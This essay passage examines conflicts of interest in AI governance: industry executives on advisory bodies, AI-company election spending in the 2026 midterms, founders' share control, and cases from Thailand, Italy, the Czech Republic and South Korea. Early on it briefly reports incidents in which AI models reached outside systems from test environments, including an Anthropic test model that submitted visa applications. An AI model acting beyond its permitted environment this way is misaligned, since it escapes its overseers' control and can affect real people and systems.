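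Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, reportedly came up with the idea. He began thinking about a pledge at a White House state dinner the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He pitched it that evening and then drafted it, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). If so, a member of the president's science council wrote the government's main statement on AI safety without the council's involvement. If the council had produced the same page, the law would have required notice, minutes and, in principle, a discussion that included people who disagreed. A president who asks companies for a promise instead of advice avoids these requirements.

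Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. The advisory committee act does not apply to the force because all its members are federal officials. Under the Cheney ruling, executives can attend its meetings without changing that.

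The impartiality rule requires officials to consider whether they should take part in matters involving a former employer for one year after they leave it. Kupor left Andreessen Horowitz for the government in July 2025, so that year had passed by the time Trump named him to the task force.

The force first met on October 15 and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems to the government, and that Clayton will help run a working group on the accord. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told the companies that late notification and inadequate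 fixes "will not be tolerated." The force has no legal powers to enforce this, but Ferguson can investigate companies and Michael's department buys from them.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body. He knows this arrangement well from his years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers have such a body, but Congress gave the commission power to approve the body's rules and overrule its decisions. An AI version without a regulator above it would be much weaker.

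At the same October meeting, the task force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability," according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The council will therefore be judging how well its own members' companies control their models. Three of the six companies that signed the accord have a founder or chief executive on the council, and Andreessen's firm has a stake in a fourth, OpenAI. Anthropic, whose chief executive argues for slower development, has nobody on it.

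Accountability for frontier models concerns a handful of identifiable companies, so this part of the report looks much more like a particular matter than general science advice does. Zuckerberg and Huang probably need waivers to work on it. The act should also require the full council to discuss the report in public before adopting it, apart from any classified material. But according to Scientific American, staff at a federally funded research center usually draft the council's reports, and subcommittees do most of the work. Outsiders may therefore see only the last stage.

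### The case for insiders

The people who defend these arrangements do not usually claim that conflicts of interest are harmless. Their argument has four premises:

1. Good AI policy depends on current technical knowledge.
2. Most of that knowledge is inside the companies.
3. Strict divestment rules would keep the people who have it out of government.
4. Bad policy costs the public more than some self-interest among its advisers.

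The incidents that led to the accord support the premise that advisory bodies need current technical knowledge. Models had reached outside systems from test environments, and an official who did not understand how such tests work could not tell whether an independent audit would have caught the problem. Someone who last worked on AI three years ago might not be able to tell either.

Many of the decisions that matter most to AI companies are not technical. Knowing how to train a model does not qualify someone to say who should pay when it causes harm, or whether states should be free to pass their own laws. Where technical knowledge matters, a head of research usually has more of it than a chief executive. A chief executive can make commitments for the company, which is useful to a government that wants them, but is then negotiating with the government rather than advising it. The need for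 expertise is therefore a good reason to bring back the kind of people who used to sit on PCAST, but not to replace them with chief executives.

Much of the knowledge about AI is inside the companies that build it. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024. The government learned of the 2026 incidents largely because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed them, and no outsider could have described them as well.

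Governments can, however, develop their own expertise. The Commerce Department has a center that evaluates AI models, and GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes agreements under which those companies give it early versions to test. Its staff can compare models from competing companies, which hardly anyone inside one company can do. But the center depends on the companies' cooperation and cannot match their pay. It also answers to politicians, so even with no shares in AI companies it can find it hard to publish results that the president dislikes. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

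Sacks took a smaller role so he could stay at his venture firm. A company founder would lose more by divesting, because selling would mean giving up control. Strict rules would therefore keep some people out.

Some experts would join the government even if they had to divest, as Henry Paulson did when he sold his Goldman Sachs shares to run the Treasury. An engineer leaving a company has much less to lose than its founder, particularly if she can defer the tax on selling her shares. Divestment deters founders and large investors most, but the government can learn what they know without appointing them. In May 2023, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators at a public hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. They asked him what he owned, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, testified beside him.

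Hearings last only a few hours, executives prepare for them with lawyers, and officials can't draft a workable export rule during one. Written comments and private technical briefings partly make up for these limits. But a witness cannot help officials choose between drafts day after day, as Sacks did. Defenders are right that this kind of help is valuable, but it is also where a financial interest can do the most harm.

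A badly drawn chip rule could cost American companies billions of dollars or help China's military, and an adviser's profit looks trivial by comparison. This is the most persuasive part of the argument from expertise in an emergency, when the government has no time to find someone else. Donald Nelson gave Truman this answer in 1942.

Self-interest is one of the ways governments get bad policy, so the argument from expertise is wrong to treat the two as separate problems. An adviser who knows little but has no stake in the industry can be wrong in any direction, and colleagues may correct him. One who owns shares in it is likely to be wrong in its favor, and if his colleagues own shares too, their mistakes add up instead of canceling out. The government could often choose someone who knows nearly as much and owns nothing that the decision affects, so the fair comparison is between the insider's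 extra knowledge and the extra risk of bias. The knowledge probably outweighs the risk when an engineer explains a failed test, but it is hard to see how it could when a company's owner helps judge whether his own company is accountable.

### Two British investors

Britain has no close equivalent of the American criminal ban. Departments agree conditions with each adviser, so the government has been able to try different terms for people with similar backgrounds.

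In June 2023 the UK government made Ian Hogarth chairman of a new AI taskforce with £100 million to spend. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI startups, including Anthropic, and had recently warned in the Financial Times about a race to build "God-like AI." He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build the most advanced models. Within months the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading AI companies and began testing models before release. His appointment is good evidence against the claim that divestment drives away everyone who understands the industry, though he had not founded an AI company and had much less to give up than Zuckerberg would.

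Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which has backed hundreds of technology startups. He wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and ministers agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. He then became an adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Clifford kept his interest in Entrepreneur First, on the condition that he declare his investments and stay out of decisions that directly affected them.

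Those terms were easier for Clifford to accept but harder to apply, because his plan covered computing power, government purchasing and copyright, and so would probably affect every AI startup in some way. Musicians and writers objected to its call for looser rules on using their work to train models, and some critics pointed to his investments. There is no evidence that he wrote the plan to benefit those investments, and many people without such investments wanted the same changes. Hogarth's critics could not make that complaint about Anthropic once he had agreed to sell his stake. In both cases the conditions depended on the adviser's good faith and on enforcement by the government that had wanted to hire him.

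## Election spending by AI executives and companies

Conflict-of-interest rules do not cover people who pay to get others elected. Elon Musk spent about half a billion dollars helping Republicans in the 2026 midterms, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $116 million. Election law allowed this even though their companies had business before the government, and mostly required only that the money be reported.

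### How the money moves

In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The president of OpenAI could therefore give a candidate no more than any other individual could. Companies could not contribute to federal candidates from their own funds.

Donors can get around the limits by giving to super PACs. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies and unions may spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Two months later, an appeals court ruled that groups that only spend independently may raise unlimited sums. Federal contractors still may not give to super PACs in federal races, which matters to AI companies that sell to the Pentagon, but the ban does not stop their executives and shareholders from giving their own money.

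Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be another organization. Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which gave the same amount to Texas PAC, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026). Someone who looked up Texas PAC's donors would have found only the fund, and would have needed to look up the fund's donors to find Musk.

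Some nonprofits may spend money on elections as long as that is not their main purpose, and they generally don't have to disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls such groups "dark money" and counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms.

Super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two, but they report their donors much later. The last report before the election on November 3, 2026, covered gifts up to October 14. Voters could not see later gifts until December 3, when the filings showed that Musk had given another $40.9 million. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, spent more than $170 million of its $471 million in the last three weeks (Greenwood, 2026, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*).

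Spending on ballot measures has no limits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that companies may spend freely on them, partly because a vote on a law involves no candidate who could owe them a favor. In January 2026 OpenAI pledged $10 million to a proposed California measure on children's use of AI.

State elections have their own rules, and many states let companies give much more freely than federal law does. Meta has concentrated on the states, where most American AI laws are written. It set up several super PACs to support state candidates of both parties who are friendly to the industry, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million. National totals for AI election spending usually count only congressional races, so they leave this money out.

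### Why this is not a conflict of interest in law

Only someone with an official duty can have a conflict of interest, and a donor such as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has no official duty to be impartial about AI policy. A politician he helps does have a duty, but the law does not treat a campaign contribution as her financial interest, because she may not spend it on herself. She never receives the money a super PAC spends. The criminal conflict-of-interest ban in section 208 also does not cover members of Congress.

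A senator can therefore vote on an AI bill a week after AI investors have spent $5 million to elect her. She breaks the law only if she agreed to trade her vote for the money, which is bribery. A practical argument for this rule is that nearly every member of Congress gets help from people who want something from Congress, and if that disqualified members from voting, few could vote on anything.

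The Supreme Court defines corruption just as narrowly. In 1976 it upheld limits on contributions to candidates, because a large gift could be one side of a corrupt bargain or look like one, but it struck down limits on independent spending. *Citizens United* extended the protection for independent spending to companies. The majority reasoned that a candidate does not control independent ads, which may even hurt her, so they are a poor way to pay for a favor. It added that "ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption." In 2014 the Court confirmed that Congress may limit campaign money only to prevent an exchange of favors or the appearance of one.

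In *Republic, Lost* (2011), the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that an institution can be corrupt even if nobody in it takes a bribe. James Madison wanted the House of Representatives to be "dependent upon the people alone." Lessig argued that members now also depend on a tiny number of funders, whom they must satisfy before voters get a choice. By his estimate, members spent between 30 and 70 percent of their time raising money, and they learned to avoid positions that would make fundraising harder without anyone having to ask them.

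In September 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., his largest gift to a Trump committee. He later wrote that their giving reflected support for policies that advance American innovation. OpenAI and others had lobbied for the order against state AI laws, which Trump signed in December. On the Court's view, the gift was corrupt only if Trump signed the order in return for it, and there is no evidence that he did. He had other reasons to sign, and David Sacks was pressing him to. On Lessig's view, the question is whether a president's party should depend on donors who have so much at stake in his decisions.

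Defenders of the Court's position argue that money pays for speech, since nobody can reach millions of voters without it, and that voters are free to ignore what they hear. They also distrust limits written by politicians, because incumbents have an interest in keeping challengers quiet. The legal scholar Richard Hasen, who favors limits, objects to Lessig's argument because politicians also depend on unions, newspapers and activists, so Lessig's real concern seems to be that the funders are so few and so rich. That is a complaint about inequality, and since 1976 the Court has refused to let the government restrict some people's speech to make others' relatively louder.

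Hasen is probably right about the law, but the free-speech defense also depends on voters knowing who is talking to them. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one and praised prompt disclosure for letting citizens hold politicians accountable. Voters don't get prompt disclosure when donor reports appear a month after the election or when nonprofits don't name their donors.

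### Musk's money

Musk spent about $290 million in 2024 to support Trump and other Republicans, and Trump then brought him into the White House. In May 2025, after spending heavily on a losing candidate in a Wisconsin court election, Musk said he would spend "a lot less" in the future, but he went on to become the largest donor ever recorded in a single election cycle.

Estimates of Musk's 2026 total differ. Mesa counted $445.6 million up to mid-October, including money from a nonprofit that Musk controls. After the December filings, Bloomberg put the total at $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). CNBC put it at $515 million, according to Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026). Musk's own super PAC refunded him $20 million after the election, which may explain part of the gap.

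Most of this money had no obvious connection with AI. Musk gave it mainly to groups that work to elect Republicans in general: $216 million to his own America PAC, $168 million to the party's main Senate super PAC and $30 million to its counterpart for the House. His interests in Washington also extend well beyond xAI. For example, he has been considering a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which Democrats have signaled they would examine closely.

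Musk spent more than $200 million to help Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the Democrat, who told voters that Musk was trying to buy the state. Musk backed 106 candidates, 44 of whom lost. In November he said, "I feel pretty foolish about having spent so much money," but added that the result might have been worse without it.

### The two AI networks

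Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Andreessen and Horowitz have each given it $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave $25 million, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The group supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Its leaders modeled it on Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that had helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. One of them is also Fairshake's spokesman.

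The group wants a single national standard for AI and light regulation. At its launch, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China overtake the United States, and politicians who support those policies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate removed from a budget bill that summer.

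Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It too has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million himself. The condition on the $20 million also limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

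Donors to both Leading the Future and Public First have a private interest in the policies they support, though people who worry about AI often find Public First's money less objectionable. Leading the Future's donors would clearly profit, since Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in well over a hundred AI companies that would have fewer rules to follow. Anthropic's interest in Public First's policies is less direct, because strict rules for frontier companies would bind Anthropic too. But it already does much of what such rules require, and a law would make its competitors bear the same costs. It also sells itself to customers as the careful company. Both groups of donors may still sincerely believe that their policy is best for the country.

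Voters also cannot easily see who funds either network. Public First relies on a nonprofit that can keep its donors' names private. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

Much of the advertising had little to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA," while another ad praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." Focusing on other subjects is sensible campaigning, since one survey ranked AI 29th among 39 issues voters cared about, but it weakens the claim that the money buys a public argument about AI policy.

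The two networks create the same problem by Lessig's standard. A member of Congress who owes her seat to Public First is just as dependent on a few rich funders as one who owes it to Leading the Future. Someone who prefers Public First's policies can still be glad it exists as long as Leading the Future does too. That is a reason to want money on both sides, but it doesn't justify the system.

### The New York primary

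The two networks' most expensive contest was over New York's 12th district, a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary decides who represents it. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and he made AI central to his campaign. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

Leading the Future had announced $1 million in spending against Bores by March 2026 and eventually spent more than $8.1 million. Some of its ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, because of the company's contracts with the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

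Bores's supporters spent much more in response. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million and that other groups that favor AI regulation brought the total on his side to $19 million. The title slightly oversimplifies, because Leading the Future's money came largely from OpenAI's president and investors, and Anthropic had said that its gift was not for elections.

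Neither side got the result it had paid for. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won the June 23 primary with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, the most in any House primary of the cycle. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and then promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores.

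Lasher was already expected to win, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away. The result therefore does not establish that Leading the Future beat Bores, or that the attacks made him famous and nearly won him the race. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI." Leading the Future clearly failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat.

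### What happened in November

After New York, the AI networks became cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Data centers had become unpopular, and opponents could attack a candidate for having AI money behind her.

Crypto and AI groups spent $250 million on the midterms and lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Summaries usually combine the two industries, but crypto supplied about $170 million of the total and AI only $79 million, spread over 68 House and Senate seats. Crypto's share of the money spent on the losing side was even larger. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio, and he won. AI groups spent money in six of the nine lost races, but according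 to White's race-by-race figures, they supplied only about $7 million of the $74.7 million that went to the losing side.

The AI groups also did not lose as a team, because they were often on different sides. These are the main competitive races in which Sataua and White found money from the two networks:

| Race | What the money was for | Network | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, with a pro-data-center group | No |
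| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | No |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Florida, 25th district | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Public First | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | No |
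| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Yes |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. The simplest explanation is that Democrats had a very good year, winning both chambers of Congress. The best evidence that AI money itself did some harm is Graham's race, in which her opponent called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

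### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs often publish their win rates. Fairshake said after the midterms that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) grouped the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

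A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. The rate counts a $50,000 gift to a safe incumbent the same as a $64 million defeat in Ohio. It also depends on when the counting stops. In March 2026, Leading the Future won all three Republican primaries it had entered. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said this all but guaranteed three new allies in Congress, but one of the three, Buckhout, lost in November.

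### What losing does not show

Some donors now regard the money as wasted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. Defenders of *Citizens United* can fairly cite all this, because voters heard an enormous amount of paid speech and often did the opposite of what it urged.

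Political money can do more than win elections. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PACs are partly sending a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state who is considering an AI safety bill knows what happened to Bores. If she drops the idea, Leading the Future has succeeded without spending any money on her, and this effect won't show up in election results.

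The threat of election spending may have helped weaken New York's RAISE Act. The super PAC Leading the Future named New York as one of the first four states where it would operate, and about four months later Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a weaker version of the bill. She may have feared the super PAC, been persuaded by the companies' lobbyists, or thought the original bill went too far. A successful threat leaves very little evidence, so the super PAC's influence is hard to prove or refute.

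The threat is probably weaker now than it was a year ago. Fairshake frightened politicians because it had beaten Brown, but Brown is returning to the Senate. Although Bores lost, he attracted $19 million in support, so an ambitious politician might decide that writing an AI safety bill is a good way to win wealthy backers. That would weaken Leading the Future's influence over politicians and strengthen Public First's.

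There is better evidence that money buys access. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an activist group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Only 2.4 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when the request described the supporters as constituents, compared with 12.5 percent when it described the same kind of people as donors. If donations buy access, spending on safe seats makes more sense. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates who were likely to win, and those who did will be in Congress when it next considers overriding state AI laws.

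A 2003 review of about 40 studies by Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues found that contributions usually had no clear effect on how members of Congress voted. Those studies predate super PACs, and most concern much smaller sums. They also can't measure influence over which bills reach a vote. Political scientist Alex Keena makes a similar point about Musk in *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that big donors have less effect on who wins than on what a party talks about.

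The access that donations bring also has limits. Musk's money helped him get into the White House in 2025, but almost all of it went to Republicans. Democrats, who take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, have promised to investigate his companies and his ties to Trump. Leading the Future has protected itself better by giving to both parties and ending the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

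## Owners who hold elected office or ministries

An owner who wins an election or joins a cabinet makes government decisions himself, while a donor has to rely on the politicians he supports. The owner's conflict of interest depends on which ties to the company he keeps. He can keep the dividends and any rise in the value of his shares. He can keep his voting rights, which let him choose directors and approve or block a sale. He can also keep informal authority over the staff, who know what he wants and may expect him to return.

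Most ethics rules concern an official's income from a company. The American criminal ban on conflicts of interest depends on a "financial interest" and does not apply to presidents or members of Congress. A founder who had given away nearly all his shares and left the board could have little money at stake and still decide who runs the company.

### Why votes are harder to give up than shares

An official with an ordinary portfolio loses little when a trustee replaces her Nvidia shares with an index fund, but a founder who sells his shares can permanently lose control of his company. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each and generally turn into ordinary one-vote shares if he sells them. If he sold them to take office, he could not buy that control back when he left.

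The founder could instead put his shares in a trust and let the trustee vote them. But he would still learn from the news who had joined the board and whether the company had merged, so the trust would not keep him from knowing how the company was being run. A trustee who expected to hand the votes back would also have good reason to vote as he wished. Recusal is no better, because it limits only what he does as an official and leaves him free to choose the company's directors.

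### Zuckerberg's plan for government service

In April 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed a new class of non-voting shares. Under the terms set out with *Note from Mark Zuckerberg* (2016), shareholders would receive two of the new shares for each one they held. Zuckerberg could then have given away two-thirds of his shares without losing any votes. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had promised to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives.

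Facebook reported in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) that a special committee of directors had unanimously recommended the plan and that Zuckerberg took no part in the board's vote. The board also wanted to limit his control by converting his ten-vote shares into ordinary ones if he left the company's leadership, according to Reuters' *Facebook’s Board Wants to Keep Mark Zuckerberg From Strong-Arming His Successor* (2016).

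Facebook's proxy statement allowed its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to take "voluntary" leave to serve "in a government position or office," Fortune (2016) reported in April. Another Fortune (2016) article reported in December that he would keep control of the company for two years, the length of a House term or half a presidential term. The proposal dealt only with the company's concern that he might be distracted. It was not Facebook's job to address the public's concern that he might govern with the company's interests in mind.

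Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016 (Griffith, 2016, *Facebook Investors Approve Mark Zuckerberg’s Three-Class Share Structure*), but Zuckerberg had about 60 percent of the votes and could have passed it alone. Some other shareholders sued. Court papers showed that Marc Andreessen had been texting Zuckerberg advice while sitting on the special committee that was supposed to bargain with him. One message was about how to word the government clause without alarming shareholders about Zuckerberg’s commitment.

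Facebook withdrew the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for decades without it. The withdrawal meant that neither the government clause nor the rule ending his control when he left management took effect. The older arrangement stayed in place and had no such rule, so he was freer to keep his votes while in government office than he would have been under the plan. He now controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares.

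Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 separates voting power from ownership even more sharply. Fortune described the terms that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the board. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they would keep that vote after doing so. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

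An Anthropic founder in office would have less power over the company than Zuckerberg would have over Meta. Zuckerberg can elect all of Meta's directors, whereas most of Anthropic's are elected by a trust whose trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. A founder who joined a cabinet could also leave the holding company without Anthropic changing hands, because the other six founders would keep the vote. Leaving would not end the founder's informal authority, particularly if the founder were Dario Amodei, whose sister Daniela is Anthropic's president.

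### An AI entrepreneur in parliament

No owner of a frontier AI company has won public office in a contested election. Musk announced a new political party in July 2025 but soon dropped the idea, and he cannot become US president because he was born in South Africa. China's legislature includes technology founders such as Liu Qingfeng of the speech-AI company iFlytek, but its members do not face competitive elections.

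People from smaller AI businesses have run for office. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer and novelist who helped found two software startups, came fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. In 2025 he founded Team Mirai, a party that wants to use technology to make government more open, and that July he won a seat in the upper house of parliament. The party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

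Japanese legislators must report their shares publicly but may keep them. Under a stricter code, ministers should stop trading and put their shares in trust. If Anno still owns part of an AI company, he has the same kind of conflict of interest when he votes on AI as Zuckerberg would, but on a far smaller scale. His voters would almost certainly have known about it, since his work in AI was one of the main reasons to vote for him.

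### Telecoms, television and farming

Evidence of what happens when the owner of a very large company runs a government comes only from other industries. Three prime ministers kept different parts of their businesses, and South Korea has tried to stop its officials from keeping any part of theirs.

| | Income | Votes | Informal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaksin Shinawatra, Thailand, 2001–2006 | Kept through relatives, a court ruled | Kept in the same way | Probably kept |
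| Silvio Berlusconi, Italy, under a 2004 law | Kept | Kept | Kept, with his children in senior posts |
| Andrej Babiš, Czech Republic, under a new trust | Given up for life, but his descendants will inherit | Passed to a trustee | Hard to tell |
| Officials covered by South Korea's share law | Lost when the shares are sold | Lost when the shares are sold | Not covered |

Thaksin Shinawatra founded Shin Corporation, which ran Thailand's largest mobile phone network under a government concession. Thai law barred ministers from owning more than 5 percent of a company, and he and his wife passed their shares to their children and other relatives before he became prime minister in 2001. In January 2006 the family sold its stake of nearly half the company to Singapore's state investment firm for 73 billion baht, about $1.9 billion, and paid no tax on the sale. Large protests followed, and the army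 overthrew him that September.

In February 2010 Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that the shares had been Thaksin's all along and that his government had favored the company. Among other things, the government had cut what the phone network owed the state and had a public bank lend money to Myanmar, which spent some of it on services from Thaksin's satellite business. The court confiscated 46 billion of the 76 billion baht the authorities had frozen.

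The judges let Thaksin keep roughly what the shares were worth when he took office and seized the whole increase. Thai share prices in general had more than doubled over the same period, so the amount seized doesn't measure how much his policies helped the company. The generals who had removed him had also appointed the investigators. But his family owned the shares and his policies helped the company, so the case is good evidence that an owner can comply with a limit on shareholdings without giving anything up.

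Berlusconi openly controlled Italy's three main private television channels. When he returned to power in 2001, he promised to settle the conflict of interest within 100 days. Three years later, parliament passed a law that banned ministers from managing companies but not from owning them. Berlusconi gave up the presidency of his football club, AC Milan, but kept his television business, where two of his children held senior posts.

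The Italian law restricted the posts Berlusconi could hold in his companies but not the income or votes he got from his shares. It also defined a conflict narrowly, as a decision that both specifically benefited the assets of a minister or his family and harmed the public interest. Hardly any decision can be shown to meet both conditions, because a government can nearly always give a public-interest reason for what it does. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in 2005 that the law was unlikely to have much effect.

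The Czech rules are tougher and have changed several times because of Babiš, who founded Agrofert, a farming, food and chemicals group, in 1993. A 2017 law, which both critics and supporters call Lex Babiš, made him move the group into two trust funds, according to VSquare. Eunews notes that these were not real blind trusts. Babiš could appoint and dismiss the people who supervised them, and EU auditors concluded in 2021 that he had kept some control. He took the company back after he left office.

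After Andrej Babiš's party won the Czech election of October 2025, President Petr Pavel would not appoint him prime minister until he explained what he would do about Agrofert, his business group, according to Reuters' *Czech election winner Babis will move his business group to trust*. Babiš promised to give the company up "irrevocably," AP reported in *Czech populist billionaire Andrej Babiš to move business to a trust* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that an independent trustee would run the company and an independent "protector" would oversee the trust until Babiš died, when his descendants would inherit the company. He became prime minister again on December 9.

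This is much better than the first pair of trusts, if the trustee really is independent. Yet Babiš knows what the trust owns, and a subsidy for Agrofert still makes his family richer. As prime minister he also has a say in the EU budget, which funds many of those subsidies. In May 2026 the European Commission asked for more legal analysis of the trust and for assurances about the companies he had left out of it, according to Statement's *Brussels Reviews Babis Conflict-of-Interest Case over EU Funds* (2026). Those companies presumably include his clinics and laboratories.

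In July 2026 Babiš admitted that Agrofert had paid him a dividend of about €175 million before the transfer, according to Statement's *Babis Cashed Out Agrofert Dividends amid EU Investigation* (2026). There is nothing improper about an owner paying himself from his own company, but the dividend means that he gave up less than the whole business he had owned during the campaign.

### South Korea's rule: sell or use a trust

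South Korea has the strictest of these laws and has applied it to people from AI companies. The law covers officials who must disclose their property, including elected ones, and some less senior officials in finance. According to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Blind Stock Trusts*, a covered official who owns more than 30 million won (about $20,000) of shares relevant to the job must sell them or put them in a blind trust. The total includes shares owned by a spouse, parents, grandparents, children or grandchildren. Officials can ask a committee to rule that their shares are not relevant to the job.

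The duty can also arise later, such as when the shares rise above the limit or a legislator moves to a new committee. Bizhankook reported that one lawmaker had to account for his shares in the internet company Kakao and other businesses because he sat on the finance committee. American law would have let him keep the shares and vote.

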